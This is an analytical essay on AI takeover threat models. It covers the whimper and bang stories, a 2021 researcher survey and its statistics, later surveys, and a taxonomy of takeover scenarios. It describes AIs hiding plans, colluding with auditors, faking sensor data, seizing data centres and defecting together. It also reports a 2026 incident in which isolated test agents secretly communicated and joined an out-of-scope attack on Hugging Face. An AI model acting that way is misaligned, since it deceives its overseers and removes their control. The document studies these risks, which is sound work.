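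Shah eventually gave probabilities, assuming that there was no sudden jump and that people hadn't solved the problem by the time AIs capable of each kind of damage were doing a significant amount of work. He put a 95% chance on minor deception, such as a cleaning robot knowingly sweeping dust under a rug; 90% on offences comparable to embezzlement; 60% on a major incident, such as an AI blowing up a building after hiding its plans from everyone; and 20% on a failed takeover attempt. He said the 20% mostly reflected his reluctance to rule anything out.

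Kokotajlo's mutiny shows that progress can be gradual without any failed takeover attempt occurring. It doesn't establish that every AI would avoid smaller crimes, since all of them would have to be patient and judge correctly what they could get away with. The original bang story includes early failures, which puts it closer to Shah, but Christiano thought they might be too small to provoke an adequate response, which is closer to Kokotajlo's view.

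### Clarke and Martin, and the whimper

In September 2021, Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin listed homogeneity among the variables for comparing takeover scenarios. They noted that it has important consequences for cooperation and conflict between AIs, but they didn't discuss it further or include it in the three variables they used to tell the scenarios apart.

Clarke and Martin made one related remark about the bang, that the point of no return would probably come sooner if the AIs happened to learn similar objectives or were good at cooperating. Such AIs could pool their resources, so each would need less capability for the group to take control. Because Clarke and Martin treated similar objectives as only a possibility, they left room for a bang among AIs with quite different goals.

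In most respects, the whimper depends much less on homogeneity. Its AIs have different jobs and pursue different measures, such as a company's profit or the number of complaints against the police. They don't have to fail together, because there is no decisive moment. Similarity between the AIs might matter more near the end, if people tried to replace them and the AIs needed to organise resistance.

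The whimper does seem to require one kind of similarity, though. If some developers could train powerful AIs to pursue what people really want, those AIs could help repair the damage, as Shulman argued under Christiano's post. The story is therefore most plausible if nearly every developer can train only for what is easy to measure. Hubinger described something close to this in his exchange with Shah, when he said that AIs might be unable to optimise for human values because they can optimise only for simple proxies. He wasn't discussing the whimper, so the connection is an inference. AIs with different designs and goals could still share this limitation.

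### How similar current models are

Researchers can measure whether current models make the same mistakes, though not yet whether future AIs will share hidden goals. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On the first, which covered 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the second, which covered 349 models and about 12,000 questions, most with more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

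Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues, working separately in 2025 with a different measure, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If this continues, advanced AIs could become more alike even without the copying and licensing that Hubinger expected.

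Similar errors can cancel the benefit of using several models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a majority vote among 15 models on legal questions. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the correct answer to 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, a majority would be right on more than 99% of questions.

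These figures don't directly measure how often models fail together. Suppose two models each get 10 out of 100 questions wrong, but only two of those questions are the same, and the models give the same wrong answer to each of those two. They agree on 100% of their shared errors, but they share errors on only 11% of the 18 questions that at least one of them got wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure of the second kind, which is more relevant to the bang story because it also reflects how often both models fail.

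Matching errors may also have ordinary explanations. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions and found that models from the two companies shared some confident errors. It suggests that the models may have absorbed similar biases or misconceptions in training, or that some questions were flawed. The sample was small, and one comparison, based on only 12 questions that both models got wrong, wasn't statistically significant.

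Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, around 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently at random. This resembles the ten-AI calculation, since many separate decisions can go against the same person at once. But the comparison overstates the effect of shared errors, because good models should agree to some extent about which applicants suit a job.

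Applying any of these results to the bang story is an inference. The results make it more plausible that AIs from different companies would misread the same unusual situation and fail together, which could help start a cascade. They are much weaker evidence about joint defection, because two models can confuse the same legal terms without sharing a goal.

An incident in July 2026 gave some evidence about cooperation between AIs. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reported that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and that 700 of them then joined an unsanctioned attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Redwood Research, which investigated with METR, noted that the tests involved several models, so the agents weren't all copies of one. According to a Greek news report, Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της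 OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*, many agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their test, and with few exceptions they took part anyway, so the other 500 or so didn't necessarily refuse.

The agents' easy cooperation fits Hubinger's expectations, although they all came from one company. But they cooperated to cheat on a test, not to gain the lasting influence that Christiano's AIs seek, and they didn't wait until people were unable to respond. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, called the incident a major warning shot and thought it might be the last. Shah's definition of a warning shot would certainly include it. Hubinger's is harder to apply because he required a deployed model to cause the harm, and these agents harmed an outside company while they were still being tested.

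## The researcher survey published in 2021

The arguments about agency and homogeneity involved only a few people, mostly in comment threads. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked a larger group how likely they thought the whimper and the bang were compared with other AI catastrophes. In August 2020 they invited 135 AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 (56%) replied. They published a summary of the results in June 2021.

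Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky had described the original AI catastrophe scenarios. By 2020, critics had challenged those scenarios, and other writers had proposed alternatives, often in informal blog posts. Clarke and colleagues thought it was no longer clear which scenarios experts found most plausible.

Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, roughly meaning that humanity had died out or permanently lost most of its potential. They then estimated the probability of each of five scenarios, with a sixth option for everything else. Their answers don't show how likely they thought a catastrophe was. For example, someone who gave the whimper 20% but thought AI had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe would put the whimper's overall chance at 1%.

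### How the descriptions classified the two stories

Clarke and colleagues described each scenario in a sentence or two, which required them to decide what distinguished the whimper from the bang.

In the scenario Clarke and colleagues called "Superintelligence", a single AI with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable enough to dominate the world, so the takeover is unipolar and the takeoff is fast. This is the brain-in-a-box scenario, which Christiano had contrasted with his own stories. Clarke and colleagues took the name from Bostrom's 2014 book, but later thought that choice was probably a mistake, because the book describes many scenarios and this is only the one most people remember.

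In the survey's version of the bang, developers accidentally train multiple AIs to seek influence. Once these AIs are capable enough, they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future. This version keeps the multipolar takeover and the motive from Christiano's story, but the timing depends only on the AIs' capability, whereas in the original it depends on a crisis that society can't recover from. A respondent thinking of Christiano's "bloodless revolutions" might have wondered whether they counted as a catastrophic failure.

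In the description of the whimper, AIs pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about, and as a result humans permanently lose "some influence" over the future. The description excludes any case in which the Superintelligence scenario or the bang also occurs. It includes nothing about the number of AIs or how quickly people lose influence. Respondents had to distinguish the whimper from the bang by what the AIs pursue and how much people lose.

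"Some influence" matches the end of Part I, where human values are one force among many, but not Christiano's later comment that a robot takeover might follow after about a year. If the AIs in such a takeover were still pursuing measurable proxies, people would lose all their influence, as in the survey's bang, but nobody would have trained the AIs to seek influence. One respondent might count this as a whimper because losing all influence includes losing some, another might count it as a bang because it ends with people losing all influence, and a third might choose "other".

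The exclusion also means that the survey's whimper category covers only whimpers without a bang. Christiano thought both stories could happen in the same future, with the whimper first, but the survey would count that future only as a bang. If 16 of 100 hypothetical AI catastrophes counted as bangs and 18 as whimpers, and half the bangs began as whimpers, the whimper would occur in 26 cases but be counted in only 18. The survey can therefore show how likely researchers thought a whimper was to be the whole catastrophe, but not how likely they thought it was to be part of one.

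The last two scenarios don't involve an AI takeover. In "War", AI developments worsen a war between humans, and people's deliberate actions cause the catastrophe. In "Misuse", someone causes a catastrophe by intentionally misusing AI outside such a war. "War" can overlap with the bang, because a war is one of several crises that could trigger the bang in Christiano's story. Respondents could distinguish the two by asking whether the people fighting or the AIs did the decisive damage, but this might be hard to tell if the AIs were running the armies.

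### The results

Respondents did not clearly favour any one scenario. The median answer for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The means were higher, between 15% and 18% for the five scenarios and 25% for "other". Three months later, Clarke and Sammy Martin used the survey to justify their choice of scenarios for a taxonomy and gave more detailed figures from the full results.

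| Scenario | What causes the catastrophe | Mean share |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single hostile AI that rapidly becomes capable enough to take over | 16% |
| Bang | Many AIs that seek influence | 16% |
| Whimper | AIs that pursue easily measured goals, if neither scenario above occurs | 18% |
| War and misuse together | People who fight a war made worse by AI, or who misuse AI | 26% |
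| Other | Anything else | 25% |

The 26% for war and misuse conflicts with the original summary. If each of the five means was at least 15%, the means for war and misuse should add up to at least 30%. Clarke and Martin may have calculated the 26% by subtracting 49% for the three takeover scenarios and 25% for "other" from 100%. All six means in the summary add up to more than 100%.

Missing answers could explain this. Clarke and colleagues had asked respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. Suppose one person gives each of the six options 16.7%, while another skips misuse and gives the other five 20% each. Both sets of answers total 100%, but the means total about 108%, with 18.3% for each of the five options and 16.7% for misuse, which only one person answered.

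### Why the medians don't add up

The median respondent gave the three takeover scenarios a combined probability of 50%, while the medians for the separate scenarios add up to between 30% and 37.5%. These figures are compatible because the median of a total can differ from the sum of the medians. For example, if three respondents each gave 50% to a different scenario and 0% to the other two, the median for every scenario would be 0%, but the median combined probability would be 50%.

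| Respondent | Superintelligence | Bang | Whimper | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| B | 10% | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Mean | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 50% |

Each respondent gives a different scenario the highest probability. The median for each scenario is still 10%, because two of the three people gave it 10%, and it would stay the same whether the third gave it 11% or 50%. Each person's total, however, includes their highest answer in full. The means in this example are close to the survey's actual means, so the real answers may have had a similar pattern, with most people giving each scenario a low probability and a minority giving it a much higher one.

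Clarke and Martin reported a combined mean of 49%, although 16%, 16% and 18% add up to 50%. They explained that adding the distributions and then taking the mean gives a different result from adding the means. This would be right for medians but it's wrong for means. If the same $n$ people answer all three questions, and person $i$ gives the scenarios probabilities $s_i$, $b_i$ and $w_i$, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i+b_i+w_i)=\bar{s}+\bar{b}+\bar{w},$$

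however much the respondents disagree. Rounding is enough to explain the missing point. For example, means of 15.6%, 15.7% and 17.6% round to 16%, 16% and 18%, but their sum is 48.9%, which rounds to 49%. Missing answers could also have contributed, because the three means might come from slightly different groups of people. The error doesn't affect the main result, that respondents on average gave the three takeover scenarios about half of the total.

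### How much the researchers disagreed

Similar averages could mean that respondents all found the scenarios about equally likely, or that they had strong but conflicting opinions. Clarke and colleagues concluded that respondents disagreed considerably. In the survey, 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario a probability of 10% or less, 89% did so for at least two, and 64% for at least three.

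These percentages show that individuals didn't spread their probability evenly, but they don't by themselves show that people disagreed. If all 75 people had given the six options 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 40% in the same order, each would have rated three options at 10% or less, and they would have agreed completely. However, if individuals spread their probability unevenly and the group's averages are still nearly equal, different people must favour different scenarios. Rohin Shah drew this conclusion when he summarised the survey for his newsletter.

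Answers to each question varied widely. For Superintelligence, a quarter of the answers were at or below 5% and a quarter were at or above 20%. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more. Clarke and colleagues also calculated the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between individual answers and the mean. It was 13 percentage points for Superintelligence and between 9 and 18 points across all six options.

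To show how large these numbers are, Clarke and colleagues compared them with an extreme case. Suppose respondents belong to six equal camps, and each camp is certain of a different option. For any one option, a sixth of the respondents answer 100% and the rest answer 0%, so the mean is 16.7%. The believers are 83.3 points away from the mean and everyone else is 16.7 points away. The mean absolute deviation is therefore

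$$\frac{1}{6}\times 83.3+\frac{5}{6}\times 16.7\approx 27.8$$

percentage points. No set of answers with the same mean can have a larger deviation. In general, the maximum for a mean of $m$ is $2m(1-m)$, which for Superintelligence's mean of 16% is about 27 points. The actual deviation of 13 was nearly half of that, so the researchers were about halfway between complete agreement and complete polarisation.

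The respondents weren't very sure of their answers. Clarke and colleagues asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 6, where 0 meant they had answered at random and 6 meant they were as certain as people are about the odds on a fair die. The median was 2. Many who disagreed with other respondents were probably giving rough guesses, and might have changed them after hearing a good argument.

Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked in the comments whether people who favoured one scenario also tended to favour another. Clarke posted the correlations and said that only some pairs were correlated, and only weakly. He added that the correlations might have been stronger if respondents had also rated scenarios they had barely thought about. The correlations are hard to interpret anyway, because someone who raises one probability has to lower another. If six probabilities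 always total 100% and vary by the same amount, their correlations must average −0.2, even if nobody thinks the scenarios are connected. Still, Clarke's answer gives no sign that the same people favoured the whimper and the bang, although both came from the same short post.

Of the respondents, 69% said they had lowered their estimate for the Superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues cautioned that these people might have come to think some other catastrophe would happen first, rather than come to doubt a fast takeoff. Almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, and someone who had once considered only one scenario would give it a lower estimate once there were five. The figure also depends on how well people remembered their earlier views.

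### What the numbers can support

The whimper's mean was two points higher than the bang's, which is very weak evidence about which story researchers found more likely. If all 75 people answered both questions, one respondent moving 75 points from the whimper to the bang would have made the means equal. A change of roughly that size is plausible, since each scenario received 70% or more from at least one person. The residual rule also lowers the whimper's share by an unknown amount.

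The combined figure for takeover is more reliable, because respondents who disagreed about whether a particular future was a whimper or a bang could put it in different categories without changing the total for the two. Clarke and Martin thought the combined figure was, if anything, too low, because at least a few respondents had explicitly described variations on the three takeover scenarios when writing about "other" scenarios. Clarke and Martin concluded that their taxonomy covered between 50% and 75% of the probability, and probably closer to 50%.

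"Other" scored higher than any named scenario, but that doesn't make it the leading scenario. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten pointed out that a catch-all option should usually score highest in a list of speculative possibilities, because it includes everything that isn't on the list. The five named scenarios together still received about three quarters of the total. Clarke and colleagues were more interested in the fact that most of the "other" scenarios that respondents described had no public write-up.

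Another reader of the same blog questioned whether Superintelligence belonged on the list, arguing that a very intelligent AI isn't a catastrophe in itself, but that its intelligence is what makes the other problems so dangerous. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips converts the world into them. This reader saw it as an example of the whimper's problem, a badly chosen goal, in an AI powerful enough to cause extinction. On that view, the survey mixes two kinds of category, since Superintelligence describes how powerful one AI becomes and how fast, while the whimper describes what is wrong with the AIs' goals. A single AI that rapidly took over the world in pursuit of an easily measured goal would fit both, and only the exclusion in the whimper's description determines where it is counted.

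Readers found a different problem in the survey's definition of catastrophe. Clarke and colleagues included any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A commenter on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* pointed out that the definition would cover a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AI would have prevented if anyone had built it in time. One of the survey's authors replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so clearly. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to count them. Another commenter objected that the question combined the dangers of too much AI with those of too little, which call for opposite responses.

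Schuett accepted the criticism of the definition. His best guess was that most participants hadn't thought of catastrophes caused by having too little AI and that these cases hadn't meaningfully distorted the results, but he wasn't sure. He also acknowledged other limitations, especially that the scenarios weren't mutually exclusive, and said people should treat the results only as an indication of which scenarios researchers found most plausible. The problem with the definition matters less for the whimper and the bang than for war and "other", since a catastrophe caused by having too little AI couldn't be an AI takeover. But if some respondents included such cases and others didn't, they were dividing up different sets of catastrophes.

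In October 2021 Clarke wrote about what he had learned from running the survey. The team had tested it on about ten people, who completed it aloud during a call. Several times the team made a change that one tester had suggested, and the next tester recommended reversing it. Clarke gave the example of whether to make the scenarios mutually exclusive. The final version excludes some overlaps but leaves others, such as the one between the "bang" and war scenarios.

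Clarke thought the team had asked for precise probabilities of imprecisely defined scenarios. Respondents could interpret the same question differently without anyone noticing. The whimper's "some influence" is an example. One person might count any future in which companies and governments permanently follow bad metrics, even if people still control most of what happens, while another might count only futures in which people have almost no control left. The first person would probably give the whimper a much higher probability, even if both expected the same future.

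Clarke also said that nobody on the team had experience with surveys, and that they hadn't chosen a method of analysis in advance but had mostly hoped interesting findings would emerge from the data. This is a reason to be more sceptical of broad conclusions, though it matters less for simple figures such as medians. He wished they had asked more open-ended questions or considered interviews. Several readers had found the answers to the two open-ended questions the most interesting part of the results.

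The choice of respondents also affects the results. The researchers surveyed had already chosen to work on AI risk, so they might take all three takeover scenarios more seriously than other experts would. Clarke and colleagues named a dozen organisations they had contacted, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy. Their list, which may be incomplete, doesn't include DeepMind or OpenAI, where Christiano worked when he wrote the two stories. It is also unknown whether the 60 people who didn't reply would have answered differently.

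In March 2023 Maxime Riché tried to use the results to set priorities by matching each scenario with a field of work. He calculated that improving cooperation would be about half as important as solving the hard version of AI alignment. Clarke doubted that the survey could support this, because respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and one kind of work can reduce several risks. Better cooperation, for example, might make both war and an AI takeover less likely. Riché replied that uncertainty wasn't a reason to ignore the survey unless better information existed. He also thought the three takeover scenarios overlapped little with the two in which people do the damage. This reasonably defends the 50% total, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the whimper and the bang.

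### The unpublished paper

Clarke and colleagues said in June 2021 that they might publish the full results later. Clarke and Martin cited a preprint called *Existential Risks from AI: A Survey of Expert Opinion*, but it seems never to have appeared. Scott Alexander described some of its contents in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* on Astral Codex Ten and noted that it wasn't public.

According to Alexander, researchers tended to worry slightly more about scenarios related to their own field. People in government and policy gave more weight to war and misuse, and people in technical work gave more to alignment failures. He found the graphs hard to read but thought the difference was roughly 10% versus 15%. The difference might arise because researchers know more about the dangers they study, or because they choose to study the dangers they already consider most likely.

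Alexander reported that the paper's median estimate of the risk of an AI-related existential catastrophe was about 10%, rising to about 25% if nobody made a directed effort to prevent it. Individual estimates ranged from 0.1% to 100%. He concluded that even people who work on alignment mostly give unaligned AI only about a 10% chance of causing human extinction. But the survey's definition of catastrophe also covered war, misuse and futures in which humanity survives but falls far short of its potential. If takeover accounts for about half of the total, the typical estimate for an AI takeover would be nearer 5%. This figure is approximate, since multiplying two medians doesn't necessarily give the median of the product.

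Alexander's account also changed the two stories. He called the whimper "Goodharting ourselves to death", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In his version of the bang, a crisis might cause many AIs to switch to their real goals at once, or just one important AI, such as one that controls nuclear weapons. He also allowed for "one (or a few)" AIs in the Superintelligence scenario. The survey had distinguished the bang from Superintelligence by the number of AIs, and that distinction is much weaker in Alexander's version.

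He was surprised that war and misuse hadn't scored higher. He had expected these more practical dangers to come first, since people could use AI to cause a disaster before anyone built an AI that could take over. His reasoning depends on how soon the different kinds of AI arrive, which Clarke and colleagues didn't ask respondents to consider when dividing up the probability.

### What later surveys asked

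No survey up to 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison between the whimper, the bang and other scenarios. *AI Risk Surveys* (2023), by AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, lists six surveys of AI experts but only two of AI safety and governance experts. One is the survey by Clarke and colleagues. The other, by Bensinger, went to about 117 people and received 44 responses.

Bensinger asked researchers how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first as a result of too little technical safety research, and then as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, respectively. The second question covers the whimper, the bang and the Superintelligence scenario together, since in each one AIs do something their users didn't intend.

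In September 2022 a reader asked Clarke whether anyone was running similar surveys of AI researchers in general. Clarke cited large surveys from 2016 and 2022, but said they asked about the overall probability of very bad outcomes and not about scenarios in detail. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers. According to its methodology *FAQ*, the new version was very similar to the earlier ones, apart from some added questions and an expansion from two publication venues to six. An overall probability of extinction, such as the 2023 median of roughly 5%, covers both gradual and sudden loss of control.

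Some questions leave out the whimper altogether. A 2022 forecasting tournament led by Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock asked about the chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 humans alive by 2100. The median AI expert put that chance at 3.9%. That figure doesn't include a whimper in which billions of people live on comfortably under institutions they can no longer steer.

The interviews in McLean's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) came closer to what Clarke had wished for. McLean asked 17 AI safety experts for the most likely way that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Seven at least partly accepted the story of takeover by a misaligned AI, and two explicitly rejected it. The two who discussed whether one AI or many would end up in control both thought one was more likely. McLean warned readers not to treat silence as disagreement, because the interviews didn't all cover the same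 topics. He also recommended the earlier survey as a more rigorous study of a similar question, but gave its sample size as 135, the number of people invited.

Daniel Filan, one of the experts McLean interviewed, imagined AIs running an economy that hardly needed people. At some point it would stop making sense for humans to be in charge, and they would end up in something like a wildlife preserve, perhaps in Australia. Like the whimper, this scenario has no obvious turning point, but people lose control because the economy no longer needs them, and the AIs don't have to be pursuing bad proxies. Respondents to the 2020 survey would have had trouble deciding whether to classify it as the whimper or "other".

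A commenter on the 2021 survey had proposed asking people about separate features of a scenario instead of ready-made stories. The features would include whether takeoff was fast or slow and what kind of AI was involved, and software would then group the plausible combinations. Without ratings to narrow them down, there were tens of millions of combinations. This method would let researchers test whether the features that make up the whimper or the bang go together. A respondent could, for example, expect many AIs and a sudden loss of control without accepting the rest of the bang story.

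More recent surveys have compared broad kinds of risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) set out to measure how convincing experts found various threat models, or risk scenarios. An expert can find several scenarios convincing, or none, so these ratings don't show how experts would divide the probability of a catastrophe among the scenarios.

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed its attendees, who lead work on existential risk. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The organisers also asked whether each risk should get more or less of the community's resources, on a scale from −2 to +2. AI-enabled takeover by humans, such as a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78 on average, while takeover by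 misaligned AI scored −0.14. These scores don't show which risk attendees thought more likely, because a risk can be likely but already receive plenty of attention. The organisers also didn't divide misaligned takeover into kinds.

Attendees also disagreed about what permanent disempowerment meant, much like the problem with "some influence" in 2020. One wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans like those alive today remained. Another thought disempowerment quite likely but said it wouldn't necessarily make the future bad. A third doubted that most people control how they spend their time even now.

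## The 2021 taxonomy by speed, number of AIs and kind of misalignment

On 8 September 2021, Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin published a taxonomy that compares the whimper and the bang with five other stories of AI takeover. One was the brain-in-a-box scenario. Survey respondents had assigned about half of the probability to that scenario and the two 2019 stories combined. Andrew Critch, Daniel Kokotajlo and Christiano had described the other four in informal posts. Clarke and Martin had been confused about how these stories were related, and they warned that they might have misread some of them.

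Clarke and Martin thought three variables were enough to tell the seven stories apart. Speed is whether AI capabilities jump within a very short period, much faster than past progress would suggest. Polarity is whether one AI takes over or many do. Alignment is which undesirable goals the AIs pursue, and whether the misalignment is outer or inner. Clarke and Martin classify both 2019 stories as slow and multipolar. The two stories differ only in alignment, because they classify the whimper as outer-misaligned and the bang as inner-misaligned.

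Clarke and Martin define outer and inner alignment more loosely than Hubinger and colleagues do. They treat outer alignment as a matter of degree that depends on how far the training objective encourages the behaviour people want. Inner misalignment could arise if, for example, gaining resources helped with nearly every task in training. Training could then favour an AI that cares about resources for their own sake and later pursues them at people's expense.

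Clarke and Martin listed six further variables, including agency and generality (how wide a range of tasks the AIs can do), but these two don't vary across the seven stories. They said explicitly that all seven, including the whimper, are about highly agentic, generally capable AIs. They found takeover by non-agentic AI implausible because such systems are by definition worse than humans at planning for the future. This argument applies only to takeover, and people might still lose control to a process that nobody plans, which Clarke and Martin left for later work.

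### The other five stories

Clarke and Martin split the brain-in-a-box scenario into two versions. In the outer-misaligned version, developers train the AI on a bad objective, such as maximising production, and it adopts exactly that goal. In the inner-misaligned version, it picks up some arbitrary goal during training. They suspected most people who worried about a brain in a box were thinking of inner misalignment, as Yudkowsky was. They also doubted the difference would affect events much, because either AI would start by seizing power. But an AI with a goal that people can recognise might be easier to bargain with or blackmail early on.

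The next two stories come from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which the AI researcher Critch posted on 31 March 2021. In his Production Web story, competing firms sell software that gives management advice, and managers discover that it can do their jobs. Companies that automate outpace the rest. Automated firms in materials, construction and utilities start trading with each other, and eventually need nothing from companies outside their network. Goods become so cheap that nobody can make a legal case against the firms, and even their board members can't tell whether the firms are serving people or only appeasing them. When people finally agree that the firms' objectives threaten human survival, the facilities are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The firms gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

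Critch's Flash Economy is a much faster version of the Production Web. A company releases bargaining software that lets developers create autonomous organisations, and dozens exist by day 60. By day 150 they have business deals with almost every major company. By the end of the first year they are building 100,000 free houses a day, and their anonymous news sites have given people a favourable view of them. In the second year, three of them start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. To avoid fighting, they divide the planet and the space above it into three conical sectors. Humans die out for the same reason as in the Production Web.

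On 7 April 2021, a week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. He assumed that alignment was somewhat harder, and society more competent, than he expected, and that inner misalignment was a surprisingly small problem. The AIs try to keep the world looking good to people and their sensors. As the economy becomes too complicated to understand, people judge AIs by results. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors and reports revenue it doesn't have. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because the drones can fake the messages coming out of it.

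People fix each problem by adding sensors and penalising any fraud they discover later. Eventually only AIs understand the sensors well enough to build new ones. The AIs then break into some sensors, destroy others, seize the data centres and stop anyone who tries to intervene. Every report stays perfect even though people are dead or powerless.

Kokotajlo's story, from August 2019, begins much like Christiano's, with many misaligned AIs working across the economy. One AI then buys more hardware, invests more in improving itself and pulls ahead until it has a decisive strategic advantage. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later called one of his key arguments "importantly flawed" and offered an improved version. The scenario is useful in the taxonomy because it is the only slow one that ends with a single AI in charge.

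### The placements

| Story | Growth in capabilities | AIs that take over | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box, outer version | Fast | One | Outer |
| Brain in a box, inner version | Fast | One | Inner |
| Flash Economy | Fast | Many | Outer |
| Whimper | Slow | Many | Outer, mildest |
| Sensor story | Slow | Many | Outer, worse |
| Production Web | Slow | Many | Outer, worst |
| Bang | Slow | Many | Inner |
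| Soft takeoff to a decisive strategic advantage | Slow | One | Either |

Three different stories are all "slow", "many" and "outer", so the three variables distinguish them only if alignment includes how bad the training objective is. No story had been told for one combination, in which capabilities jump, many AIs take over and the misalignment is inner. Such a story would combine the "bang" with the Flash Economy, so that several AIs become superintelligent within months and all of them have learned to seek influence.

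Clarke and Martin took the division into slow and fast stories from Critch, whose post doesn't mention Christiano's whimper or bang. Critch drew a grid that crosses slow and fast takeoffs with unipolar and multipolar ones. He marked both unipolar cells as outside the scope of his post and filled the multipolar cells with his own stories. Judging by his headings, the whimper and the bang would probably both belong in the slow, multipolar cell with the Production Web.

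Critch uses "unipolar" and "multipolar" somewhat differently from Clarke and Martin. He calls a scenario multipolar if several superpowers use AI, whereas Clarke and Martin count the AI systems that take over. If one world government deployed a million separate AIs and lost control to them, the scenario would be unipolar in Critch's sense and multipolar in Clarke and Martin's. Christiano's stories both mention rival states and many AIs, so they are multipolar in both senses.

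Critch also says his slow stories "play out slowly", which fits the whimper better than the last days of the bang. The end of the bang looks more like Flash War, a story in his fast group. In it, two countries set their detection systems to retaliate automatically, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. But no AI in Flash War seeks influence or ends up in charge. Clarke and Martin didn't include it, presumably because it isn't a takeover.

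Kokotajlo's scenario complicates the polarity variable because a world with many AIs can turn into a world with one. In a comment on the taxonomy, a co-author considered how likely this was. Suppose AI makes technology advance 100 times faster, but rivals still take as long as they do today to copy one another. A project with a one-year lead would then be effectively a century ahead. But if copying also became 100 times faster, a one-year lead would be as hard to obtain as a 100-year lead is now. The co-author expected something in between, with AI development speeding up more than the spread of improvements, so that faster takeoffs make a multipolar outcome less likely by some very uncertain amount. Christiano made a similar connection in *What failure looks like*.

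It is also unclear how large a lead an AI would need. Economic reasoning suggests that a project would need a substantial share of the world's output or computing power to defeat everyone else. But Hitler went from controlling a tiny share of the world's resources in 1920 to a large one 20 years later. Critch thought multipolar disasters were more likely than unipolar ones. In the comments on his own post, he put at least a 10% chance on two or more cultures gradually giving up control of their technology until humanity died out this century, and at most about 3% on a unipolar takeover. Carl Shulman replied that a rebellion by AIs from several companies or countries was a substantial possibility, but so was the alternative.

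### Why the bang counts as slow

Clarke and Martin label the bang "slow" because their speed variable measures the growth of AI capabilities. In the bang, AIs improve gradually and take on more of society's work over a period of years. The story ends with automated systems failing one after another during a crisis, possibly within hours, but the AIs needn't become any more capable during that time, because the crisis only changes their incentive to cooperate.

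Crossing the growth of capabilities with the loss of control separates the two 2019 stories, which the speed variable alone can't do.

| | People lose control gradually | People lose control suddenly |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities grow gradually** | Whimper | Bang |
| **Capabilities jump** | Flash Economy | Brain in a box |

Only the rows of this table come from the taxonomy. The columns are inferred from the stories, and the bottom-left cell is less obvious. In the Flash Economy, several AIs become superintelligent within months, but people then spend a year or more growing dependent on them, and most are delighted with the results. The sensor story doesn't fit neatly into either column because people gradually lose their understanding of the world, and the AIs then seize the sensors too quickly for anyone to notice.

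Christiano's wording can be confusing because he described the speed of two different things. In 2019 he called the whimper a "slow-rolling catastrophe" and wrote that influence-seeking could cause "sudden breakdowns". Both phrases describe the disaster, but when he discussed fast takeoff in the same post, he meant the progress of the technology. Clarke and Martin grouped the two stories together because they sorted them by his assumptions about AI progress. Sorting by the speed of the disaster would separate them. Their placement is right for the variable they defined, but it leaves out the contrast between gradual and sudden disaster that gave the stories their names.

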